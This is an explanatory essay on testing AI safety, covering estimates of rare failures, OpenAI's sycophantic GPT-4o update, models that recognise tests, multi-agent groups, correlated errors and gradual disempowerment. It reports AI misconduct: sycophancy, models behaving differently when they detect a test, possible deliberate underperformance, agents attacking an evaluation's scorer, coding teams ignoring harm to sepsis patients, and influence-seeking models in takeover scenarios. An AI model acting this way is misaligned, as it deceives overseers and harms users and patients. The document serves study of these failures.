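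Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn of a problem, though the true risk could still be 1% when the forecast is 0.1%. Over a wider range of test sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling whole answers. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the forecasts were still fairly accurate.

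The method assumes that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where the distributions differ, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, found that the method usually overestimates the risk, which is the safer error. But it can underestimate the risk if the test misses a rare kind of prompt that often causes failures. For example, a model's refusals might stop working when users write in a particular cipher. If no test prompt uses the cipher, the trend among the other prompts won't reveal these failures.

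Estimating a small probability by repeated sampling takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needed 10 to 20 times fewer. Researchers make an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, sample from it, and then correct for the difference. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each of those 50 is 1,000 times as likely to come from it as from the original. The original's probability of a harmful answer is then about 50/500 divided by 1,000, or one in 10,000. Pernice and Aranguri used a similar idea on a small model, Qwen 3 4B, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*.

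### When test cases differ from real use

Suppose a model never fails in short conversations but fails in 0.5% of long ones. Its developer tests it on 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are long. The test has a 61% chance of finding no failures, and the rule of three would then put the failure rate at no more than 0.03%. If 20% of real conversations are long, the true rate is 0.1%, more than three times that bound, and the model will fail about 100,000 times in 100 million conversations.

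The developer could avoid this mistake by drawing the test cases from recent use or a small trial release. That works less well when use changes. As Jones and colleagues point out, people find new uses for a model as it becomes more capable, and attackers adjust their prompts to its defences.

A fault can go unnoticed even in conversations with real users if nobody measures it. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT.

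### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check the company made before releasing a model update. It ran automated evaluations of the model's personality and of skills such as maths and coding. Its experts spent time talking to the model. Its safety evaluations mostly covered the harm a malicious user could do, but also included questions about subjects such as suicide and health. It also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing version.

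The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some of the experts said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. None of the release evaluations tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's behaviour specification discouraged it and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the experts' unease alone, and it chose to release it.

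The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

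OpenAI first explained, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a longer account published on 2 May, it added that the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

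The A/B test could hardly have detected sycophancy, because people often like a model that agrees with them. A sycophantic update was at least as likely as a sound one to get good ratings, and a larger trial would only have confirmed that users were pleased. OpenAI would have learned more by measuring how often the model agreed with users who were wrong. The experts' unease was vague, but they were more likely to feel it if something was wrong with the update.

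OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to consider blocking a release over behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, even when the A/B results were good and the evidence of a problem was qualitative. Other changes included giving more weight to hands-on testing, improving the automated evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes letting volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The new evaluations should help catch the same fault again, but heeding testers' unease may matter more for faults that nobody has yet thought to measure.

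### Failures that testers do not draw out

Testers may also miss a failure because they give up too soon or ask in the wrong way. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing dangerous instructions, one attempt probably won't produce them, but someone who tries it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting them at least once. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts a model usually refuses have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. A tester who tries each prompt once therefore measures the risk from a casual user rather than a persistent one.

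The best wording for a question can differ between models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Questions that Needham and colleagues chose in 2025 because they worked well on GPT-4.1 understated other models' ability by up to 0.08. A developer who used only those questions could have mistaken poor wording for a model's inability to recognise tests.

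A model might also deliberately do badly on a test. Li and colleagues assumed that the models answered honestly, but neither they nor earlier researchers had tested this.

### Models that recognise a test

Li and colleagues chose questions to suit each model and tested 12 models on 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of the three companies with closed models in the study, the newest model scored highest. In the 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

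The researchers asked about tests directly, so such scores are closer to an upper limit on what models notice unprompted than to a measure of it. The transcripts of real use came from public sources and may not resemble the traffic a company sees. The ratings also depended on which model was in those transcripts, as conversations with Claude models generally looked more like real use.

Open models seem to be worse at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of 37 did better than chance on chat transcripts, with a top score of 0.71. On prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose, the top score fell to 0.62, and some of the better models dropped to about chance because they had mostly been recognising the format. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that behaves better whenever a question looks like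 a test will still produce misleading results.

Other researchers count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. The rate depends heavily on the test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, gave a rate of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning. But Li and colleagues cite a study from Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in up to a third of some runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives 10–15% in behavioural audits, while Li and colleagues report that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training.

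A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Anthropic looked for this in Claude Opus 4.6 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The tool found signs of recognition in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. But the tool also found such signs in about 4% of ordinary use, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence. Testers may be able to reduce the problem. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended on how plausible the task was, and disappeared when the researchers removed instructions telling the model to reflect on its own thinking.

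A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to a safety test only if it changes what the model does. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* discusses an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This suggests that recognising tests had been improving its results, although suppressing those features might also have made it less wary of bad requests.

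Nayan and colleagues changed the prompts instead. They gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, and on average the models complied with 18.0% of them. When they told the models that a grader would assess the response, the rate fell to 13.2%, as we would expect if models behave better in tests. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when they told the models that the situation was real. Perhaps both additions just made the models more careful. Real users seldom say that their situation is real, so neither of the two lower rates shows how the models would behave in ordinary use.

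*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* compared prompts already labelled as tests with prompts labelled as ordinary use, and found that six models refused 7.5 to 13 percentage points more of the test prompts. But the two sets contained different requests, and safety tests may contain more requests that a model should refuse. In a more direct experiment cited by Großmann, Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on texts about how evaluations work, and those models refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. To show that the improvement was confined to tests, we would also need to know how often they refused such prompts in ordinary use.

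Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks there will be no real consequences. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test, and many attacked to learn how the test's scorer worked. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues for separating the ways models think about being tested, because they affect behaviour differently. A developer who knows only how often a model recognises tests therefore can't work out how far to adjust a safety score, or even in which direction.

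### How much a clean result is worth

A clean test result is evidence that a model doesn't have the fault, even though a test can miss a fault in many ways. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the test was to catch the fault if the model had it.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 new models have a fault that makes them fail once in 1,000 uses on average, while the rest never fail. A developer runs 3,000 trials on each model, under conditions that closely resemble real use. The trials catch about 95 of the 100 faulty models. Of the 905 models that pass, about five have the fault, so a clean result lowers the probability of the fault from 10% to about 0.6%.

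If the developer runs only 100 trials, the test catches about ten of the faulty models. About 90 faulty models remain among the 990 that pass, so a clean result lowers the probability that a model is faulty only from 10% to about 9%.

A long test can be almost as weak if models recognise it. Suppose that 80 of the 100 faulty models would recognise the test and behave well throughout. The 3,000 trials would catch 19 of the other 20, leaving 81 faulty models among the 981 that pass, or about 8%. A million more trials would catch the last of the 20, but about 8% of the passing models would still be faulty. The developer would do better to make the test harder to recognise. If only 20 of the faulty models recognised it, 3,000 trials would reduce the faulty share of passing models to 2.6%.

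A clean result is also evidence only about faults the test could have caught. OpenAI's safety evaluations of the GPT-4o update may have been good evidence that it would not help a malicious user, but they were almost no evidence about whether it was sycophantic.

Developers can estimate a test's chance of catching a fault by running it on models known to have that fault. When Anthropic planted a hidden goal in a model, the team that could only talk to the model failed to find the goal, so a clean report from a similar team would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. OpenAI could try a new sycophancy evaluation on the sycophantic GPT-4o update that it withdrew. If the evaluation scored that update no worse than the version before it, it would have missed the fault. An evaluation that tells the two versions apart might still miss subtler sycophancy, so OpenAI would need to try it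 on other faulty models too.

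## Why well-behaved models can form badly behaved groups

Even if a model passes a long, realistic test and behaves as well as the result suggests, the inference from tests to safety still needs its second assumption, that a deployment is safe whenever its model behaves well. Developers now often run several copies of a model together, with one planning the work and the others each doing part of it. Researchers can check the assumption by giving the same task to such a group and to a single copy, then comparing the results.

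### A consultancy staffed by one model

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, made this comparison on 12 tasks. In ten of them, a group of agents with different roles acted as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, based the scenarios on large enforcement actions by US federal agencies. One client was a regional bank that wanted a bigger market share and higher profits. The lender Countrywide Financial had allegedly pursued these goals through discriminatory lending.

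In the other two tasks, the group was a software team. One team wrote a program to recommend news articles, where false articles tended to attract more views. The other wrote a program to decide, on a limited budget, which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

An AI judge scored each consultancy proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics score measured how well the proposal followed the constitution Anthropic publishes to specify how its Claude models should behave. The single agent also received a list of the consultancy's roles and an instruction to simulate their discussion, so role-playing alone does not explain the difference.

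With Claude Opus 4.1, groups did better than single agents on business and worse on ethics. The ethics gap on the consultancy tasks averaged 2.92 points, partly because single agents refused more requests and a refusal got a perfect ethics score. Groups rarely refused as a whole, because when some agents declined to take part, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal. But after the researchers removed all refusals, a gap of 2.27 points remained. For a client that wanted to sell more painkillers, the single agents' proposals averaged 5.16 on ethics and the groups' averaged 3.42.

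An AI judge might simply prefer cautious wording. To check this, the researchers had people rate 74 proposals blind, by what each would do if carried out. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the single agents 0.72 and the groups 0.38, while the AI judge gave them 0.85 and 0.42. Both rated the single agents higher, but the gap was somewhat smaller in the people's ratings. The people agreed only moderately with the judge about individual proposals (a rank correlation of 0.57), and they were crowdworkers with no special training in ethics.

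The transcripts suggest how the groups went wrong. Agents responsible for a whole proposal raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did not. Colleagues ignored emails from the agents who objected, then left those agents off later emails. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had itself written a more balanced method, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

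Shen and colleagues also tried 90 consultancies, with 3 to 16 agents and several kinds of hierarchy, and found that the ethics gap did not depend strongly on structure. The gap depended much more on the model, as a comparison with the newer Claude Opus 4.5 shows.

| Task | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 (0–1 scale) | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 |
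| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

The gap nearly disappeared on two tasks and did not change on the third, the news task. There, Opus 4.5 scored about 0.21 higher than Opus 4.1 both alone and in groups, and a group of Opus 4.5 agents did better than a single Opus 4.1 agent. An operator choosing between models should therefore consider both the gap and how well each group behaves. The averages also don't show that Opus 4.5 groups still wrote a few proposals with very low ethics scores, including some for a client that wanted to influence an election.

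Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1, but the OpenAI models did not show this pattern. GPT-4.1 scored poorly even as a single agent, which left little room for a group to do worse. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so their groups barely functioned. Claude's constitution is not the standard for OpenAI's models, so the researchers also scored those models against OpenAI's specification. They again found differences in only some scenarios.

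### A manager and eight coders

In *Aligning AI Teams*, some of the same researchers looked for the cause (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). They had agents write a sepsis program and tested it on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

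No program could meet both goals. Catching 27 of the 28 cases means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. A budget of $1,000 per patient pays for only 14 treatments, so a program that kept to it would miss at least half the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how far to sacrifice one for the other.

In some runs a single agent wrote the whole program, and in others a manager divided the work among eight coders, who shared files but could not send one another messages. The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. The researchers also ran a news recommender task, scored by the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation. They used five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and set-up.

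| Model | Team's safety score compared with a single agent's, sepsis | Same comparison, news |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program missed about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did. Yet on the news task, the same model had the smallest gap between the team and the single agent. A developer could not have predicted either gap from tests of a single agent, or one gap from the other.

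The researchers attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less about an emergency when others are present, because each feels less responsible for acting. In a coding team, each coder may test only its own module, so nobody finds out what the whole program does to patients. Or a coder may see the program discharging people with sepsis and leave the problem alone because it is outside the coder's own module.

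To measure this, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams tested the program and noticed harm less often than single agents did. When they did notice harm, they were less likely to try to fix it.

On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams, averaged over the five models. Adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so these behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap. That doesn't prove they caused 84% of it, because the researchers assigned agents to work alone or in teams but did not assign which runs would test the program. A manager that planned well might have produced both more testing and a better program. On the news task, the same adjustment accounted for only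 16% of the gap, and even that could have been chance. So diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation of the sepsis results, but a much weaker one of the news results.

The researchers tried many ways to bring teams back to the level of a single agent. One was a "safety lead", a coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. Another was a "safety document", a statement of what the whole system had to do, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work.

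| Change to the team | Gain in safety score, sepsis | Gain, news |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Replacing the team with a single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead and document together worked most reliably, though on the news task they closed only about two thirds of the gap. Reviews by the manager, the other coders or dedicated reviewers did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole did not reliably help either, as we would expect if each coder could still leave the problem to the other seven.

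The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, so it probably worked by making individual coders more cautious. More caution is not always better, because a program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score but cost $4,000 a patient. The researchers therefore aimed to match the single agent's behaviour rather than get the highest possible score.

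Calling the coders careless would be unfair, because developers train agents to keep to their instructions, and a coder that rewrote other agents' modules whenever it disagreed with them would cause other problems. But in this case, keeping to the instructions left nobody responsible for the patients' safety.

### A bias that appears in the third round

Groups can also acquire a bias that their members do not show when tested alone. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents picked at random from a population of 24 each chose a letter. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a population. Even so, each population settled on a single letter, usually within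 about 15 rounds per agent.

Some letters won much more often than others, even with models whose agents had shown no preference in their first choice. The researchers traced the cause in a version with only two letters, Q and M, using Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.

With an empty memory, the agent chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials. The difference from half could be due to chance, and any real preference at this stage was probably under two percentage points. The agent's later choices depended on what it remembered. The table pairs each history that favours M with a version in which Q and M are swapped.

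| What the agent remembers | Chance that it plays M next | Chance that it plays Q next in the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| One mismatch, in which the partner played M | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| One match on M | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Two mismatches, the later partner playing M | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| A match on Q, then a mismatch with a partner playing M | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| A mismatch, then a match on M | 100% | 99.6% |
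| Two matches on M | 99.9% | 98.9% |

After one round, an agent keeps its letter if it matched its partner's and otherwise switches to its partner's letter. Since the two letters were about equally common in the first round, they remain so in the second, when the agent plays M 48.7% of the time.

The bias appears in the third round. An agent that has failed twice and has just seen its partner play M usually switches to M. When M and Q are swapped, the agent switches to Q less than half the time. The other histories also favour M, but less strongly. Averaged over all eight histories, the chance of playing M is now 56.3%.

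A small lead like this can grow quickly. When two such agents meet, they both play M about 32% of the time and both play Q about 19% of the time, so 62% of their matches are on M. Agents almost always repeat a letter that has just worked, so M becomes more common in the next round, and this continues until everyone uses it. With this model, the pull towards M was so strong that a population that had already agreed on Q switched to M without outside pressure.

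The experiment also tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and they favoured different letters, so we cannot assume that newer models have the same bias. A bias towards a letter is also harmless. Ashery and colleagues suggest studying conventions about gender and race next, where a bias missed by tests of single agents would matter much more.

### Does alignment compose?

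Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment "does not compose by default", meaning that a group of individually aligned agents is not necessarily aligned. This claim can be read in two ways. On the interaction reading, each agent responds acceptably to everything it encounters, and only their combined actions cause harm, as with the thousand agents that overload a shared database. On the hidden-tendency reading, each agent has a tendency to misbehave that appears only in conditions the single-model test left out, such as a narrow assignment or a colleague who disagrees.

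A tester can find a hidden tendency in a single agent by giving it a narrow assignment, an invented history or simulated colleagues. But to find a fault that comes from the interaction between agents, the tester has to run the group or work out how the agents' behavior will combine.

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested models one at a time, telling each that other models had agreed on an answer. The other models did not exist, and the answer was always wrong. When GPT-5.4 was told that two other models had agreed, its accuracy on a set of tasks for AI assistants fell from 100% to 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also accepted the wrong answer on some tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. In one set of runs, the model's reasoning reached the right answer 68% of the time, but its response gave that answer only 23% of the time. This kind of conformity is a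 hidden tendency, since it appeared with no group present. The harm it would do in a real group depends on how often the other agents agree on something false, which this experiment could not measure.

The naming game also supports the hidden-tendency reading, at least as an explanation of where the bias comes from. Each row of the table of histories describes one agent's choices, and a tester could have produced it by giving a single agent two invented rounds to remember. But interaction between agents turned a 56% preference into near-unanimity. A tester who knew only that the agent slightly favours M would have had to simulate the population to learn that M could displace Q completely.

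The sepsis experiment is harder to classify. The same model that ignored harm as one of eight coders often dealt with it as the safety lead, so its behaviour depended on its assignment. To test for a hidden tendency, a researcher could have one agent write a single module in a folder that already contains the other seven, let it see that the whole program discharges sick patients, and record whether it does anything about it. If it ignored the harm as often as the coders did, the researcher could explain that part of the problem without live colleagues. The failure to test the whole program is different because it depends on how the manager divided the work. A coder that tests only its own module has done nothing wrong if somebody else is testing the rest.

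In the consultancies, how groups handled refusals supports the interaction reading. Suppose that each copy of a model refuses a dubious request half the time, independently of the others, and that a group of ten goes ahead unless all ten refuse. It will go ahead about 99.9% of the time, although no agent has become more willing. The groups in the consultancies also dropped objectors from the emails, which selected for willing agents. But refusals explain only about a fifth of the ethics gap. The rest may owe more to a hidden tendency, since agents with narrow jobs seldom considered ethics. That tendency was not confined to groups, because when the researchers told single agents to ignore ethics on the news task, they did about as badly as the groups.

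Newer models have trouble working together too, especially when each agent serves a different person. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave between 4 and 16 researchers one agent each and a shared overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. They compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. As GPT-5.6 Sol teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. These results fit the interaction reading, since each agent could reasonably look after its own user while nobody set priorities for the group.

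Another of their experiments points the other way. Agents booking urgent patients into a full clinic often offered a later day, or an alternative to an appointment, when they should have moved a routine appointment. Instructions to each agent raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. If instructions to individuals can fix a group's failure, much of that failure probably came from each agent's default behavior. Both experiments measured how well the agents did their jobs, not how ethically they behaved.

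*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that safety depends on how agents are connected and in what order they speak, not on the model's scale or alignment. In the experiments, four agents with different roles judged invented loan applications one after another. With a small model, approval rates ranged from 67% to over 95% depending only on the order of the agents. With larger models, the rates still varied by at least 14 percentage points.

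These results show that the arrangement matters, but they don't show that the model is irrelevant. When the four agents voted separately and a fifth made the decision, the small Llama model approved 95% of applicants with poor credit, while a larger Llama model in the same arrangement approved 75%. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 closed most of the gap on two tasks without any change to the organisation, and four models set very different prices in the same simulated market. In addition, all the loan experiments used older open models. The weaker slogan, that alignment does not compose *by default*, is much easier to defend. It means that good behaviour may sometimes carry over to a group, but that nobody should assume it will.

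None of these studies proves that its agents started out fully aligned. Shen and colleagues and Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's behaviour as the standard because its developer trained it to follow a specification, but single Opus 4.1 agents averaged only 5.16 out of 7 on the painkiller proposals. A sceptic could say that the groups merely brought out faults the models already had. This would be a good objection to the claim that perfectly aligned agents form misaligned groups, but it doesn't justify inferring safety from tests. A developer has only the test results to go on, and a fault that appears only in groups is dangerous whether or not the model already had it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a poor example for either side, since many of them individually broke a clear instruction.

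### When copies make the same mistakes

Copies of a model can also cause trouble without interacting. Suppose three banks each use an AI system that wrongly rejects 10% of sound loan applications, and 1,000 sound applicants each apply to all three. Each bank will reject about 100 of them. The number who get no loan at all depends on whether the banks reject the same people.

| Correlation between the banks' errors | Rejected by any one bank | Rejected by all three |
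|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 100 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 41 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 70 |

In the last two rows, the banks share a single decision in 40% or 70% of cases and decide independently in the rest. An audit of any one bank would find a 10% error rate in all three situations. Adding up the banks' errors would give the right total, 300 wrong rejections, but would not show whether they were spread across many people or repeatedly affected the same few.

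The higher correlations in the table come from an experiment with small open models. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had agents answer questions about common misconceptions and bet on their answers. The errors of agents running the same model had a correlation of about 0.7, and those of agents running different models about 0.4. To express what this costs, the researchers used a standard formula for the number of independent forecasters that N correlated ones are worth:

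N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.7, ten agents are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and so are a thousand, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone, at 70.2%. Combining different models would raise the value of ten agents to about 2.2.

Part of the correlation comes from training models to give the answers people prefer. In one family of open models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. It also raised the larger model's accuracy from 68% to 78%, so a developer would have good reason to use it even though it can make a group of copies less useful.

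*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes an argument by Kleinberg and Raghavan that institutions sharing one model make perfectly correlated errors. In practice, randomness in a model's answers keeps the correlation below 1. When Begin and colleagues reduced that randomness, the correlation rose to about 0.85.

Buying models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

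Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none, though some of them may have been poor candidates for every job. If all 20 firms ranked applicants for the same job with one model's scores, they would all interview the same quarter, and the other 75% would get no interviews.

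But shared errors did not make everyone worse off. When the researchers let each firm hire only one person and let applicants choose between offers, the people who found jobs liked them better if all the firms used the same model, because they had more offers to choose from. A regulator might therefore prefer a single model if they care about how satisfied successful applicants are, but not if they care about people shut out of every interview.

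How much agreement between models counts as excessive depends on what it is compared with. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that if two models both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, their errors will coincide even if the models have nothing else in common. The reason three banks reject the same applicant makes no difference to the applicant, but it matters to a regulator who wants to reduce such cases. If the banks' models fail together because they share training, requiring the banks to use different models should help. If some applications are hard for any model to judge, the banks would do better to have people judge them.

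## Arguments about gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. For example, a bank can have people judge its hardest loan applications only while it still employs people who know how. If AI takes over enough work like this, people may lose their say in how banks, governments and other institutions behave. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loss could become permanent, and could even end in human extinction, even if no AI system tries to take power.

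### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that large institutions serve people fairly well, but only under certain conditions. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also steer institutions without trying, because an institution that runs on human work must keep its workers alive, trained and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

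AI could end institutions' dependence on people. Once it does most work better or more cheaply than people, a firm or government that keeps relying on people will fall behind its rivals. Strikes then lose their force, and institutions have less reason to keep people healthy and educated. Where institutions already reward something harmful, such as addictive content, AI may produce it more effectively.

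In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Firms therefore make what workers want to buy. If AI did the work, most of the money now paid to workers would go elsewhere, though people might still grow richer. For example, households might buy 70 of the 100 units an economy produces. If output then rose to 1,000 units and households bought 140, they would consume twice as much but determine the use of only 14% of output. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

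Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas and practices that compete to spread. An ideology that ruined its followers used to disappear along with them, which limited the harm it could do. Ideas that AI systems can produce and pass on might not be limited in this way. An early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

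Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. "Rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If a government raises 80% of its revenue from wages and the rest from AI profits, a policy that cuts wages by a quarter costs it 20% of its revenue. If wages supply only 10%, the same policy costs it 2.5%, and the government loses a strong reason to avoid it. The comparison with oil isn't conclusive. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, but it was one before it found oil and still depends on its citizens' work.

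When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in others too. Firms that no longer need workers can spend their profits lobbying against rules that protect workers. A remedy in one area may also move the problem to another. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy what they need, but their income then comes from a government that no longer depends much on them.

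None of this requires a model with a bad goal. Kulveit and colleagues write that the process needs no "deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems" and can continue while each system follows its local instructions. They must assume that models are capable and obedient enough for people to keep giving them work. In some of their more extreme scenarios, AI systems own themselves or exploit people for purposes useful to AI, but the main argument doesn't depend on those scenarios.

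### Two earlier accounts

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) also described a slow loss of control, but gave the models' goals a larger role in it. In the first of its two parts, trial and error makes AI very good at reaching goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can test which messages persuade people to vote for a candidate, but it can't use the same method to help them work out whether they should. A police force that used AI to reduce complaints might eventually do so by hiding its failures and suppressing the complaints. People would correct such measures until the system became too complex for them to correct unaided.

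The models in this part do have goals, but whether those goals are bad depends on what the operator intended. If the police chief wanted safer streets and the system pursued fewer complaints, its goal conflicts with his intention. If he only wanted good figures, the system did what he wanted, even though the public is still worse off.

In the second part, training produces some models that seek influence. They score well in training because behaving well helps them gain influence, and they look useful and harmless until a crisis gives them a reason to stop cooperating. In this case, people would lose control because models sought power. Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce such models. He presented both parts as results of failing to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its users want. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast,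 hold that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough to prevent disempowerment.

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, is closer to their view. In his story of a "Production Web", companies automate their management and engineering, trade more and more with one another, and escape human control. Machines eventually use up resources that people need to survive, such as drinking water and oxygen. Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, managers lose their jobs first. In another, engineers do, and in a third, banks keep up by automating themselves.

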